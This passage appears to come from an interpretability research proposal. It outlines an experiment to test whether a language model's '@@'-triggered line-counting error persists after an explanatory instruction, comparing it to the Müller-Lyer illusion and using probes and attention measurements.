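Researchers could test whether the "@@" illusion survives an explanation, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. At the start of the prompt, they would tell the model that the two at signs later in the text are ordinary characters and don't begin a new line. The instruction should describe the characters in words, since printing them could itself trigger the effect. A control prompt would contain an equally long sentence about something else. Researchers would record the model's answer, the count that a probe decodes from its activations, and how strongly the counting heads attend to "@@".

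If the answer and the count both stay wrong, and other evidence shows that the model understood the instruction, the illusion persists. If both become right, the instruction has changed the counting itself. A wrong count with a right answer would be the closest parallel to human vision, because people who have measured the Müller-Lyer lines judge them equal but still see them as unequal.

Given the architecture, we would expect a wrong count in the first two layers whether or not their work counts as perception. Heads in the first layer can read only the embeddings of the instruction's words, and heads in the second can read only what one layer has computed from them, so neither is likely to have access to the instruction's meaning. Testing whether later layers correct the count or only adjust the answer would be more informative. Examples might also work where an instruction fails, so another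 version of the prompt could include many earlier lines that contain "@@" and still break at the right width.

Anyone who can see a model's output probabilities can run the behavioural part. Reading the count and the attention requires access to the weights, so outside researchers would need an open model and would first have to check that "@@" causes the same error in it.
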